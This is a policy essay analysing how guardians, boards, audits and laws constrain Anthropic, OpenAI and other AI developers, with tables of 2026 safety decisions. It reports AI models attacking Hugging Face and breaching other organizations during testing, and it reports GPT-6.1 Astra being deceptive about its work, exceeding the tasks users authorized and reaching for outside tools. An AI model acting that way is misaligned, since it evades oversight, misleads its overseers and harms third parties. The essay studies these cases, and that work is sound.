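Independent audits could help provide the information that every enforcer lacks. A stockholder considering a lawsuit, an attorney general preparing for a quarterly meeting and a trustee choosing a director all rely heavily on what the company tells them. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Ellen Aprill says "It's really hard to know how well a company is governed" because companies don't have to publish very much. In the three-month example, an auditor could at least confirm that the test was inconclusive and that the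 directors had seen the result.

An auditor also needs a standard to judge the company by. Accountants have detailed rules for deciding whether a company has overstated its revenue, but no comparable agreement exists on how much testing is enough when a model can recognize a test. An auditor may therefore check only whether the company followed its own procedures, even if those procedures are weak.

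California's SB 53, which exposes AI developers to penalties if they break their own published safety policies, has already run into this difficulty. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain argues that this is a weaker version of the company's Preparedness Framework because it leaves out a commitment to stop developing a model that reaches the most dangerous level of capability, makes outside testing optional, and mostly covers released models. But the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI was still testing internally.

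OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework in force, so the new document did not cancel the older promises. But if the state can fine a company for breaking promises in one document, the company has a reason to put fewer promises in it. Legislators can avoid this by setting minimum requirements, but then they have to decide what to require.

Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to refer the release of a powerful but potentially dangerous model to the board. Lawmakers could start by requiring a board vote, with written reasons, after a failed or doubtful safety test. The directors could still choose to release the model, but they could not later claim they hadn't been told about the test. The written reasons would also give stockholders and attorneys general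 a record to examine, and the government would not have to judge the test itself.

The federal government has asked for governance changes without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, as NDTV Profit reported, although Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic and OpenAI already had safety committees on their boards, so the bigger changes may be the auditor and the two companies' separate promises to host outside evaluators. But a bad report from the auditor would put little pressure on a company that can leave the accord at any time.

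Delaware law lets a public benefit corporation require, in its charter or bylaws, that it publish its public benefit report and obtain regular certification from a third party. Stockholders could then complain if the board skipped the certification, and a charter requirement would be harder to abandon than the voluntary promises AI companies made at the White House.

### The case against relying on government

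Governments move slowly compared with AI companies. Bonta sued about four months after the Hugging Face attack, which is quick for a state, but OpenAI had already restarted its largest training run, and a judgment could take years. New laws usually take longer than lawsuits, and a law that names a particular test may be out of date by the time companies have to comply.

Outside enforcers also often lack expertise. Leung (2019), in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, argued that companies were better able than governments to solve the collective problems AI creates, and had the right incentives to do so. Her argument about ability remains strong, since the people who best understand a new model usually work for the company that built it. But her argument about incentives has become much less convincing. When she gave the talk, OpenAI was only beginning to take investors' money,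 and Anthropic did not exist.

Private regulators under public supervision might combine the two kinds of strength. fathomai's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* gives the example of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private nonprofit that regulates thousands of American brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a body could pay more than a government office and hire specialists faster. But the Authority regulates so many firms that no single one matters much to it, while a body that regulated half a dozen AI developers would depend on them for its fees and much of its expertise, and would find it hard to upset any of them.

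Politicians can also have strong reasons to protect AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026. About half was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the investment helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. In its 2025 agreement with OpenAI, California bargained for jobs as well as safety. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists OpenAI's commitment to stay in the state among the concessions Bonta secured. A company that can threaten to leave has some leverage over the official who supervises it, but that leverage has limits, since Bonta sued OpenAI a year later.

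Companies also try to influence the rules directly. The Markup (2025) reported that OpenAI had increased its spending on lobbying Congress sevenfold in a year and, for the first time, hired lobbyists to oppose AI bills in California. If commercial pressure can change a company's charter, it can also weaken a bill, and a weak law may do harm if it persuades people that AI companies are being properly overseen.

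Governments may even push a company to take more risk, because they want the military and economic advantages of advanced AI. A president or governor who fears falling behind another country could press for a model's release while the company's staff are asking for three more months. Outside enforcement would then work against the safety mission, and directors who can refuse investors would also have to refuse the government.

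## How to judge a governance design by the safety it delivers

Companies adopt designs like Anthropic's and OpenAI's to make themselves safer, so it seems natural to judge a design by how safe the company turns out to be. This is difficult because the three kinds of evidence can conflict: the powers guardians have on paper, how they have used them, and outcomes, meaning the harm the company's systems do or don't cause.

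Formal powers are the easiest part of a governance design to study, but they are weak evidence that it works. According to Whitehead's *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future*, most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the criteria for good governance on paper. OpenAI's board also had nearly every formal power it could want in 2023. Looking at formal powers is more useful for ruling a design out. DeepMind's founders had no legal power over Google, so it didn't take a crisis to show that they couldn't overrule it.

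The use of powers is more informative, because a board that has halted a release has shown it is able and willing to do so. Comparing companies with different structures, as Lévesque does, also helps, because an ordinary corporation like Google gives some idea of what an AI company does without guardians.

Guardians made little visible difference to whether companies kept one important safety promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, though only two of the four have guardians. But all four face the same competitors, and guardians may have affected how far each company backed away from its promise.

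### Why outcomes mislead

Catastrophes are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that one company has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 3% chance. The first has a 95% chance of going five years without one, and the second has an 86% chance. Five clean years would therefore hardly help an observer tell them apart. Even after 34 years, a clean record would be only about twice as likely at the safer company.

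Smaller incidents happen more often, but the number the public hears about depends on how closely people look for them. A company that watches its AI agents closely will discover more escapes than a careless one, and will look worse if it reports them. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, OpenAI's record would have looked better than it was.

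A good outcome may also have little to do with the design. Anthropic's founders created the Trust because they were already worried about safety, so if Anthropic has fewer accidents than its rivals, the founders' caution may be the reason.

The harm that guardians prevent by halting a release is also invisible, as in the example of the three-month delay, but outsiders can sometimes find some evidence of it. The safety staff might build their better test and find a serious fault, or a rival might release a similar model that causes damage. Even if neither happens, the delay could still have been right, just as a doctor can be right to order a scan that comes back clear.

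### Four steps from a danger to a safer outcome

Outsiders can learn more by separately examining each step guardians would have to take to prevent a harm. Suppose managers are about to release a dangerous model. The guardians must learn of the danger, judge it correctly, act, and make sure their action stays in effect. If they fail at any step, the company releases the model.

The table gives each step an invented chance of success, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying these chances gives the guardians' overall chance of stopping the release: 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084, or 8.4%.

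| Step | Invented chance of success | Overall chance if this step improves by 0.2 | Overall chance if this step never fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of the danger | 0.6 | 11.2% | 14% |
| Judge it correctly | 0.7 | 10.8% | 12% |
| Act | 0.5 | 11.8% | 16.8% |
| Make the action hold | 0.4 | 12.6% | 21% |

These guardians would stop only about 8 in 100 dangerous releases, although they do reasonably well at most steps. Strengthening the weakest step helps most, because the same absolute improvement is proportionally larger there. Raising a step's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6 multiplies the overall chance by 1.5, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 multiplies the overall chance by less than 1.3.

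This assumes that every step is equally hard to improve, but a company can send its directors more test reports much more easily than it can stop depending on a cloud supplier. The steps also affect one another. Directors who expect a staff revolt may never vote for a delay, so a board that expects its decision to hold might also be more willing to act. If raising the chance of holding to 0.6 also raised the chance of acting to 0.6, the overall chance would be about 15%.

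The steps make it easier to see what a reform can do. Christiano's appointment should help the OpenAI Foundation judge dangers, but it does little to help the Foundation enforce its decisions. Anthropic's Trust can choose directors who are willing to act, but they still depend on managers to tell them about a bad test result.

The Hugging Face attack may have resulted from a failure at the first step. OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack, but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The public doesn't know whether anyone told the Safety and Security Committee. If nobody did, the committee could not have used its power to intervene.

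### The cost of stopping the wrong models

Guardians can also stop safe models. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the guardians in the example face 1,000 releases, of which 20 are dangerous. They stop 8.4% of the dangerous ones, which is one or two. If they also delay 1% of the 980 safe ones, that adds about ten wrongful delays.

If each delay costs $5 billion, the rough estimate for a three-month delay at Anthropic, all these delays would cost about $57 billion. They would be worth it if the disasters they prevented would have caused, on average, more than about $34 billion of damage each.

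If the guardians' decisions held twice as often, that $34 billion figure would stay the same, because they would prevent twice as many disasters but also wrongly delay twice as many safe models. Better judgment would lower it to about $16 billion if the guardians' chance of judging a danger correctly rose to 0.9 and they made half as many mistakes about safe models.

This helps explain the disagreement between Weiss, who doubts that guardians' decisions will hold, and Fried and Reiter, who doubt that guardians will decide well. A company that fixes only the first problem makes all its guardians' decisions more likely to hold, including the mistaken ones.

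### What the AI Safety Index grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes its index twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the areas they knew about. They were free to weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

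Anthropic received a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. Meta received a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai all failed.

Only one of the four governance indicators concerns company structure, and the experts' evidence on it consisted almost entirely of legal forms and powers, so Anthropic's lead does not show that its Trust works in practice. Google DeepMind's whole entry was "For-profit company (part of Google)". OpenAI's entry, which the institute reused from the previous edition, did not mention the Safety and Security Committee's two formal requests for delays, although Kolter had testified about them before the deadline for evidence.

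The other three governance indicators concern whistleblowing, which affects whether guardians learn of a danger. One covers how companies have treated employees who complained, so it comes closer to measuring effect. Another is a score out of 10 for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy. Anthropic scored 5.7, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4, so having guardians made no obvious difference to the score.

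A separate channel for reports about senior executives, such as a direct line to a board committee, matters a great deal to guardians. When the institute looked for one, Google and OpenAI received full marks and Anthropic received zero. The institute also gave zero when it found no information.

The institute acknowledges it relies mainly on public information and must assume companies' official reports are truthful. The July edition also came too early to cover the Hugging Face attack or Anthropic's listing.

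### How OpenAI's critics graded its compliance

The *OpenAI Report Card* (October 2026) graded OpenAI against promises it had signed. The report card appears to be the work of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations. It mentions a letter its makers sent to California's attorney general in May 2026, and Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter the coalition sent him that month.

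The California memorandum is a good standard because OpenAI agreed to it and many of its terms are specific. On board governance, the critics concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements but not their intent. Anyone can check whether OpenAI met the requirements by counting directors and looking at dates, but the judgment about intent depends on what the critics think the two states wanted.

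On AI safety, the critics looked more at conduct. They wrote that OpenAI had removed safety from its mission and dissolved four safety teams in about two years, the last shortly before the Hugging Face attack. Losing four teams is a worrying pattern, but a company can close a team and move its work elsewhere, so the count doesn't measure how much safety work stopped.

The critics also wrote that it "was never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits. People who believe that are unlikely to judge the design favorably. Their factual findings are still useful, because readers can check them without sharing that opinion.

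### When a company rewrites its mission

A company can change the wording of its mission, which makes the mission a less reliable standard for judging its conduct. OpenAI changed its mission statement six times in nine tax filings, according to Dagens' *OpenAI drops ‘safely’ from mission statement after for-profit restructuring*.

In its filing for 2022, OpenAI described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its filing for 2024, released in November 2025, it described the mission as ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely" or the reference to financial return.

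Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, thinks the change signals that OpenAI now puts profits ahead of safety (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He also expects it to make the boards harder to hold accountable. OpenAI replied, in Dagens's paraphrase, that the wording has evolved but the underlying goal has not. The company still mentions safety when discussing its mission on its website.

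The change is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives. The company had used the shorter wording before the restructuring, alongside a promise to try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", so it did not invent a new mission for its investors. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety issues, and without the word "safely" in that mission, a director can more easily defend approving a doubtful release.

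Tax filings are also a poor guide to whether a company fulfills its mission. OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024, but that figure doesn't show whether any model became safer. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on the money, but he thought it equally important to ask whether OpenAI's product was "serving humanity as they envisioned" (*OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*, WTOP News, 2026).

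A company can also leave a standard unfinished. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not specify safeguards for models at the most dangerous capability level, because OpenAI intended to add them before any model reached it. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI later placed its Astra model at that level for cyberattacks without updating the framework. OpenAI did introduce safeguards for Astra, but outsiders had no earlier standard to compare them with.

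*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) argues that overseers need standards a company can't change for its own convenience, and suggests a charter the company has committed to in advance or international human rights law. Yoshino and Lemos both belong to the Oversight Board that Meta launched to oversee its platforms, so they are recommending something close to their own institution.

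Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a safety standard, especially when they learn about a new danger. Critics can allow for this by keeping dated copies of each version and judging conduct against both the old and the new. They can then ask who approved the change and whether the company was about to break the old rule.

### Is safety too contested to be a standard?

Some people doubt that safety can be a fair test, because experts disagree about which dangers are real. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims", according to a summary in the institute's *Press* archive. Christiano thinks a catastrophic loss of control is a serious risk within the next few years. If OpenAI's committee delayed a model because it might escape, someone with Christiano's view could call the delay a success,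 while someone with Khlaaf's could call it a distraction from better-established harms.

The companies may also end up choosing how safety is defined. The Truthout opinion article *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* warns that government-backed management of advanced AI could make the few companies building it "indispensable to defining the dangers". A company that defined safety as controlling future models could then score well even while its current chatbot harmed children.

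One reply is that people who disagree about safety can still check whether a company kept its promises. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, did this when it accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including some on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). A reader who thinks loss of control is a fantasy can still check whether OpenAI published the documents.

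Vague promises are harder to check. Earlier in the year, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the same law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said that it was complying and that its safety framework was ambiguously worded.

Checking whether companies keep their promises also favors those that promise little. Graders can partly correct for this by giving one grade for the promise and another for keeping it. People who worry about different dangers could grade the promise, so that a policy covering only one kind of danger would earn little credit.

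The disagreement about safety is therefore a good reason not to reduce a design's value to a single score. It is a weaker reason not to examine the four steps, because an outsider can take a danger the company itself has named and check whether the guardians heard about it in time, what they decided, and whether managers obeyed.

### What a company would have to publish

Companies publish very little of the information outsiders would need to answer those questions. The table lists information they could disclose about each step.

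| Step | What the company would publish | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Learn of the danger | When staff noticed each serious incident, when guardians heard about it, and what guardians received before each release | How quickly bad news reaches guardians |
| Judge it correctly | Test results, objections by safety staff, and the experts and budget available to guardians | Whether guardians could question management's account |
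| Act | Every board or committee vote on a release, with reasons, and every time an executive overrode safety staff | How often guardians intervene, and why |
| Make the action hold | Whether managers complied, how long each delay lasted, and any later change to guardians' seats or powers | Whether guardians lose influence after objecting |

The company would have to publish approvals as well as objections. Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay would mean something different if the committee had reviewed four models than if it had reviewed two hundred. He also said that nobody had pushed back against the committee. That could mean managers respected its authority, or that it had asked only for delays that caused them little trouble.

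Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to disclose much of this in the annual report that the California memorandum requires, including when the committee used its powers, what it heard about earlier incidents, and how much staff and money it has. It also asks OpenAI to publish the contract language that defines a "safety and security" decision, because without that definition outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee should have reviewed.

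Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A detailed account of a failed test could help an attacker, and directors may speak less freely if they expect the public to read their reasons. If their objections were published, guardians might also object to a few harmless releases just to look active. A company could reduce the first two problems by publishing after a delay and removing technical details, but outsiders would have to trust the company about what it had removed.

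Independent assessors could check the unedited records. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organizations that will evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI could also let one of them compare the Safety and Security Committee's minutes with the test results and incident reports. The assessor could then tell the public whether the committee knew about a danger before a release, without publishing the minutes.

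## What the companies did when safety was costly

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google have all faced decisions in which safety conflicted with making money. Outsiders know roughly what the companies chose and what those choices might have cost, but much less about how they decided.

| Date | Decision | Likely cost of caution | Who decided | Guardians' known part | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
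| July 2023 | OpenAI promises computing power to a safety team | A fifth of the computing power it had secured | Management | None known | No, the team closed in May 2024 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause without adequate safeguards | Stopping while rivals carried on | Management and the board | The board had to consult the Trust | The promise did not |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic refuses the Department of War's terms | Government business and a blacklisting | Amodei, publicly | None known | Yes, through a court case |
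| February to June 2026 | Anthropic holds back its Mythos model | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | Management | None known | About four months |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | At least two weeks of progress | Management | None known | Until late August |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses its riskier training | Several weeks of some training | Management | None known | Several weeks |
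| September 2026 | OpenAI halts training of its most capable models | Unclear | Management | None known | Until it has added safeguards |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | A product planned for October | Management | None known | OpenAI gave up the release |
| By September 2026 | Meta delays a Muse model | Unclear | Management | Meta has no guardians | Unclear |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next model | At least six weeks | Management | None known | Until January at the earliest |

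As far as outsiders can tell, managers made every cautious choice in the table. Guardians may have influenced some of them in private.

### Two promises that became expensive

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to find ways for people to control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI expected to keep buying more. If its total had grown tenfold, the promised amount would have been 2% of the new total.

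The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. Fan and Nguyen call the departures the "superalignment defection". OpenAI has since also disbanded a "mission alignment" team, according to a Platformer report cited in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*.

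The charity's board controlled the whole business during this period, so it could have ordered managers to keep the promise, but there is no public sign that it tried. A company can break a promise like this without anyone making a decision that a board would notice, because each refused request for chips looks like ordinary budgeting.

Anthropic openly gave up its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. The promise was part of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in February 2026 so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace.

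Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, describes the change as a downgrade made under competitive pressure, and Anthropic more or less concedes this in its own reasoning. Anthropic kept its promise to pause only for when it has a long lead, which is when pausing would set it back least. But such a promise is most useful when a company is level with its rivals and tempted to cut corners.

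In Anthropic's defense, a promise it would have broken under pressure was worth little, and dropping it in public at least let people adjust their expectations. Anthropic also delayed a training run later in the year, although no rule required it to. But managers can end a voluntary delay whenever they want, and the trustees lost a clear standard to hold them to.

The framework required the board to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before making any changes. The trustees' advice is not public. They may have agreed with Kaplan, or disagreed but decided the issue wasn't worth a fight over board seats. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that giving five people such consequential choices was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Outsiders can hardly tell whether that gamble has worked without knowing how the trustees responded to the biggest change in Anthropic's safety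 policy.

### Refusing the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War use its models for fully autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The department blacklisted the company. According to Voss, a federal judge ruled in August that the blacklisting was unlawful.

Anthropic objected to a particular use of its systems, not to military work in general. Mukunda, in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, notes reports that the armed forces used them in capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The company maintained its objection through months of pressure from one of the world's largest customers. A blacklisting can also cost a company more than the lost contracts if the government's other suppliers stop buying from it.

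This is the clearest case in which Anthropic accepted a cost it could have avoided by giving in. It is weaker evidence about the Trust, because Amodei led the dispute in public and he and his co-founders had strong views on the subject, so they might have refused without any trustees. OpenAI also has guardians. In 2025 it signed a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and it works with the arms company Anduril on defenses against enemy drones. Those projects differ from what Anthropic refused, so the comparison is loose, but having guardians does not seem to lead companies to the same policy on military work.

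Refusing may also have had commercial benefits, since it could attract customers and recruits who dislike autonomous weapons. Even so, few companies would seek a conflict with the Department of War to gain those benefits.

### OpenAI's pauses and the model it gave up

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The two-week pause covered training for models intended for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Voss reports that some business customers lost access to OpenAI's models in the middle of tasks, without warning.

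In late September, OpenAI paused training of some of its most advanced models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The company said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

Both pauses followed security incidents involving OpenAI's own agents, so they mostly show how the company reacts to a failure it has already seen. The three-month delay in the earlier example would be harder to choose, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Pausing training may also cost less than it seems. A company short of computing power can use the idle chips to serve paying customers, although it will eventually fall behind if its rivals keep training.

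OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to that example. OpenAI planned to release the model in October, and it was better than its predecessor at long tasks and writing. But *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the model was more deceptive in internal tests about what it had and hadn't done. The model also went beyond the tasks that users had authorized. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* adds that it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might have been unsafe.

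Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from giving up when it meets an obstacle. The model had become less likely to give up, but apparently also less obedient.

OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September, a day before its annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products. The timing was awkward because the company would have no upgrade to present after months of work. But it had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon. OpenAI gave up an upgrade but kept its main product on sale. The missing upgrade may or may not have contributed to its revenue shortfall later that autumn.

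It is also unclear how far safety and profit conflicted. A business that lets an AI agent work on its accounts or code wants the agent to ask permission and report honestly, so an ordinary software company might well have withheld a product with these faults. The test results were also clearly worse than the previous model's, which made the decision easier than it would have been with inconclusive results.

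Neither Rai nor Reporter.gr mentions the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. OpenAI's managers presented the decision to shelve the model as their own. Paul Christiano had joined the committee less than three weeks earlier, but the timing alone doesn't show that he played a part. Zico Kolter testified in court about two formal requests for delay, but he did so months before OpenAI shelved the model, so those requests can't explain the decision.

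Managers may still have expected the committee to refuse, but OpenAI might have made the same choice without a committee, given how many lawsuits and investigations it faced that autumn.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has delayed models at several stages. In October 2026, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted some outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, after its models breached other organizations during testing.

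On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

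Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees from teams that improve or run its models to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A hundred people are only about 2% of its workforce, but rivals would pay heavily to hire them. Small-scale research continued, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if the improvements were inadequate by January.

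If a three-month delay would cost Anthropic about $5 billion, as estimated earlier, a six-week delay might cost about $2.5 billion. Anthropic would lose that money only when its next model reached the market late, and it could reduce the loss by training faster later. Some of the work also protects its most valuable product, the model weights, from theft. So the delay probably cost Anthropic something, but less than its length suggests.

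Tech Trenches raises a more basic objection, that nobody outside Anthropic can check that a delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original November date and may not learn when pretraining starts. Meanwhile, the products arrived on time. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its stock-market listing. The delays affected a training run that would earn nothing for months and the general release of some newer models, which Anthropic held back until it could detect misuse better.

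Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", which partly answers the objection about evidence. Investors can sue over a false prospectus, so the delay was probably real. Anthropic also disclosed it before the listing, when bad news could have lowered its share price.

It is unknown whether the Trust played any part in the delay, but it would have struggled to impose the delay on unwilling founders. The Trust has a say in four of the seven board seats, but according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, it elects only three directors on its own. It also nominates a seventh, who could break a tie, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. On this account,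 trustees who wanted a longer delay could count on only three directors whom they could replace freely.

### Companies without guardians

If companies with ordinary structures also delay models for safety, guardians may not be the reason that Anthropic and OpenAI do. Meta is one example. ETV Bharat reported that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He said this while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown.

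The delay shows that a company can hold back a model without a Trust or a charity. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through special shares, so investors could not have removed him for waiting. In that respect he is more like Anthropic's founders than like a chief executive whose stockholders can vote out the board. His example is also a warning about relying on a founder's judgment. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard*, an opinion article, argues that after Facebook's listing in 2012 he used its mission of "connecting people" to justify changes that made the site more divisive.

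Google, an ordinary corporation without guardians, gave up military business under pressure from its staff but later dropped the commitment. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, it decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, less than seven years later. Anthropic's more recent refusal has lasted less than a year so far.

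Google seems to have slowed down least in 2026. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan page hostile to Amodei's proposals. The page also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. But Anthropic and OpenAI each released at least three models that autumn. Google may also have delayed models without announcing it, since it has never promised to put safety first and so has less reason to publicise a delay.

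### Lévesque's comparison

Maroussia Lévesque's report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, is the most direct attempt to compare AI companies' governance structures with their conduct. She compares Google, an ordinary corporation, with Anthropic and with OpenAI at each stage of its restructuring. If structure mattered much, OpenAI's behavior should have changed as its structure did, and Anthropic should behave differently from Google.

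Lévesque finds that the companies differ in form but "ultimately move to the beat of the market". She attributes this to the cost of AI, which forces them to keep raising money. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the report, Lévesque (2026) expects stock-market listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but also to give activist shareholders more ways to press companies to do so.

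Her comparison covers only three companies, which differ in their founders, products, size and age as well as in their legal form, so a difference in conduct could have many causes. Similar conduct is hard to interpret too, because competition from the same rivals could hide the effect of legal form. Google is also an imperfect baseline, because its co-founders hold a majority of its votes and DeepMind's founders shared many of the worries that led to the founding of Anthropic and OpenAI.

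Her explanation also fits Google poorly. Google makes large profits and could pay for its AI research without new investors. If the need to raise money were the main cause, Google should have found it easier than Anthropic to slow down, but it doesn't appear to have slowed down. Fear of losing customers to competitors would better explain the behavior of all three companies.

Her claim that the companies resolve "any tensions" in favor of financial interest goes further than the evidence. Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War is a strong counterexample, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a possible one. Her report also came out on 19 November, before Amodei's essay on the six-week delay. Her more modest conclusion, that "corporate structure alone does not force" companies to live up to their missions, fits the record well, since no structure compelled either company to keep the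 promises it abandoned.

By contrast, Ofir and Levine-Schnur think a company's form does shape its ability to serve the public, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The two views are compatible if a good structure allows caution without ensuring it, and a bad one can make caution difficult.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer. Altman agreed within hours. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already been discussing a shared standards body, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

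The essay also contained a promise to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, which the company could do without anyone else's cooperation. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. In his later proposals for legislation, Amodei described evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, who could check a company's safety measures and how it applied them.

Hosting evaluators costs far less than delaying a model, so the promise is weak evidence of how much money either company would give up for safety. It is useful because it makes other promises easier to check. An evaluator with an employee's access could confirm when Anthropic planned to start pretraining, when it started, and whether the security work was finished. But evaluators can't stop a release, and a company that hosts them voluntarily can send them away.

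In his follow-up essay on 30 November, Amodei called for laws that would bind every leading developer. He proposed making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei calls this a first step, but the wait he is asking Congress to require is at least four times as long, which suggests how much caution a company will accept alone.

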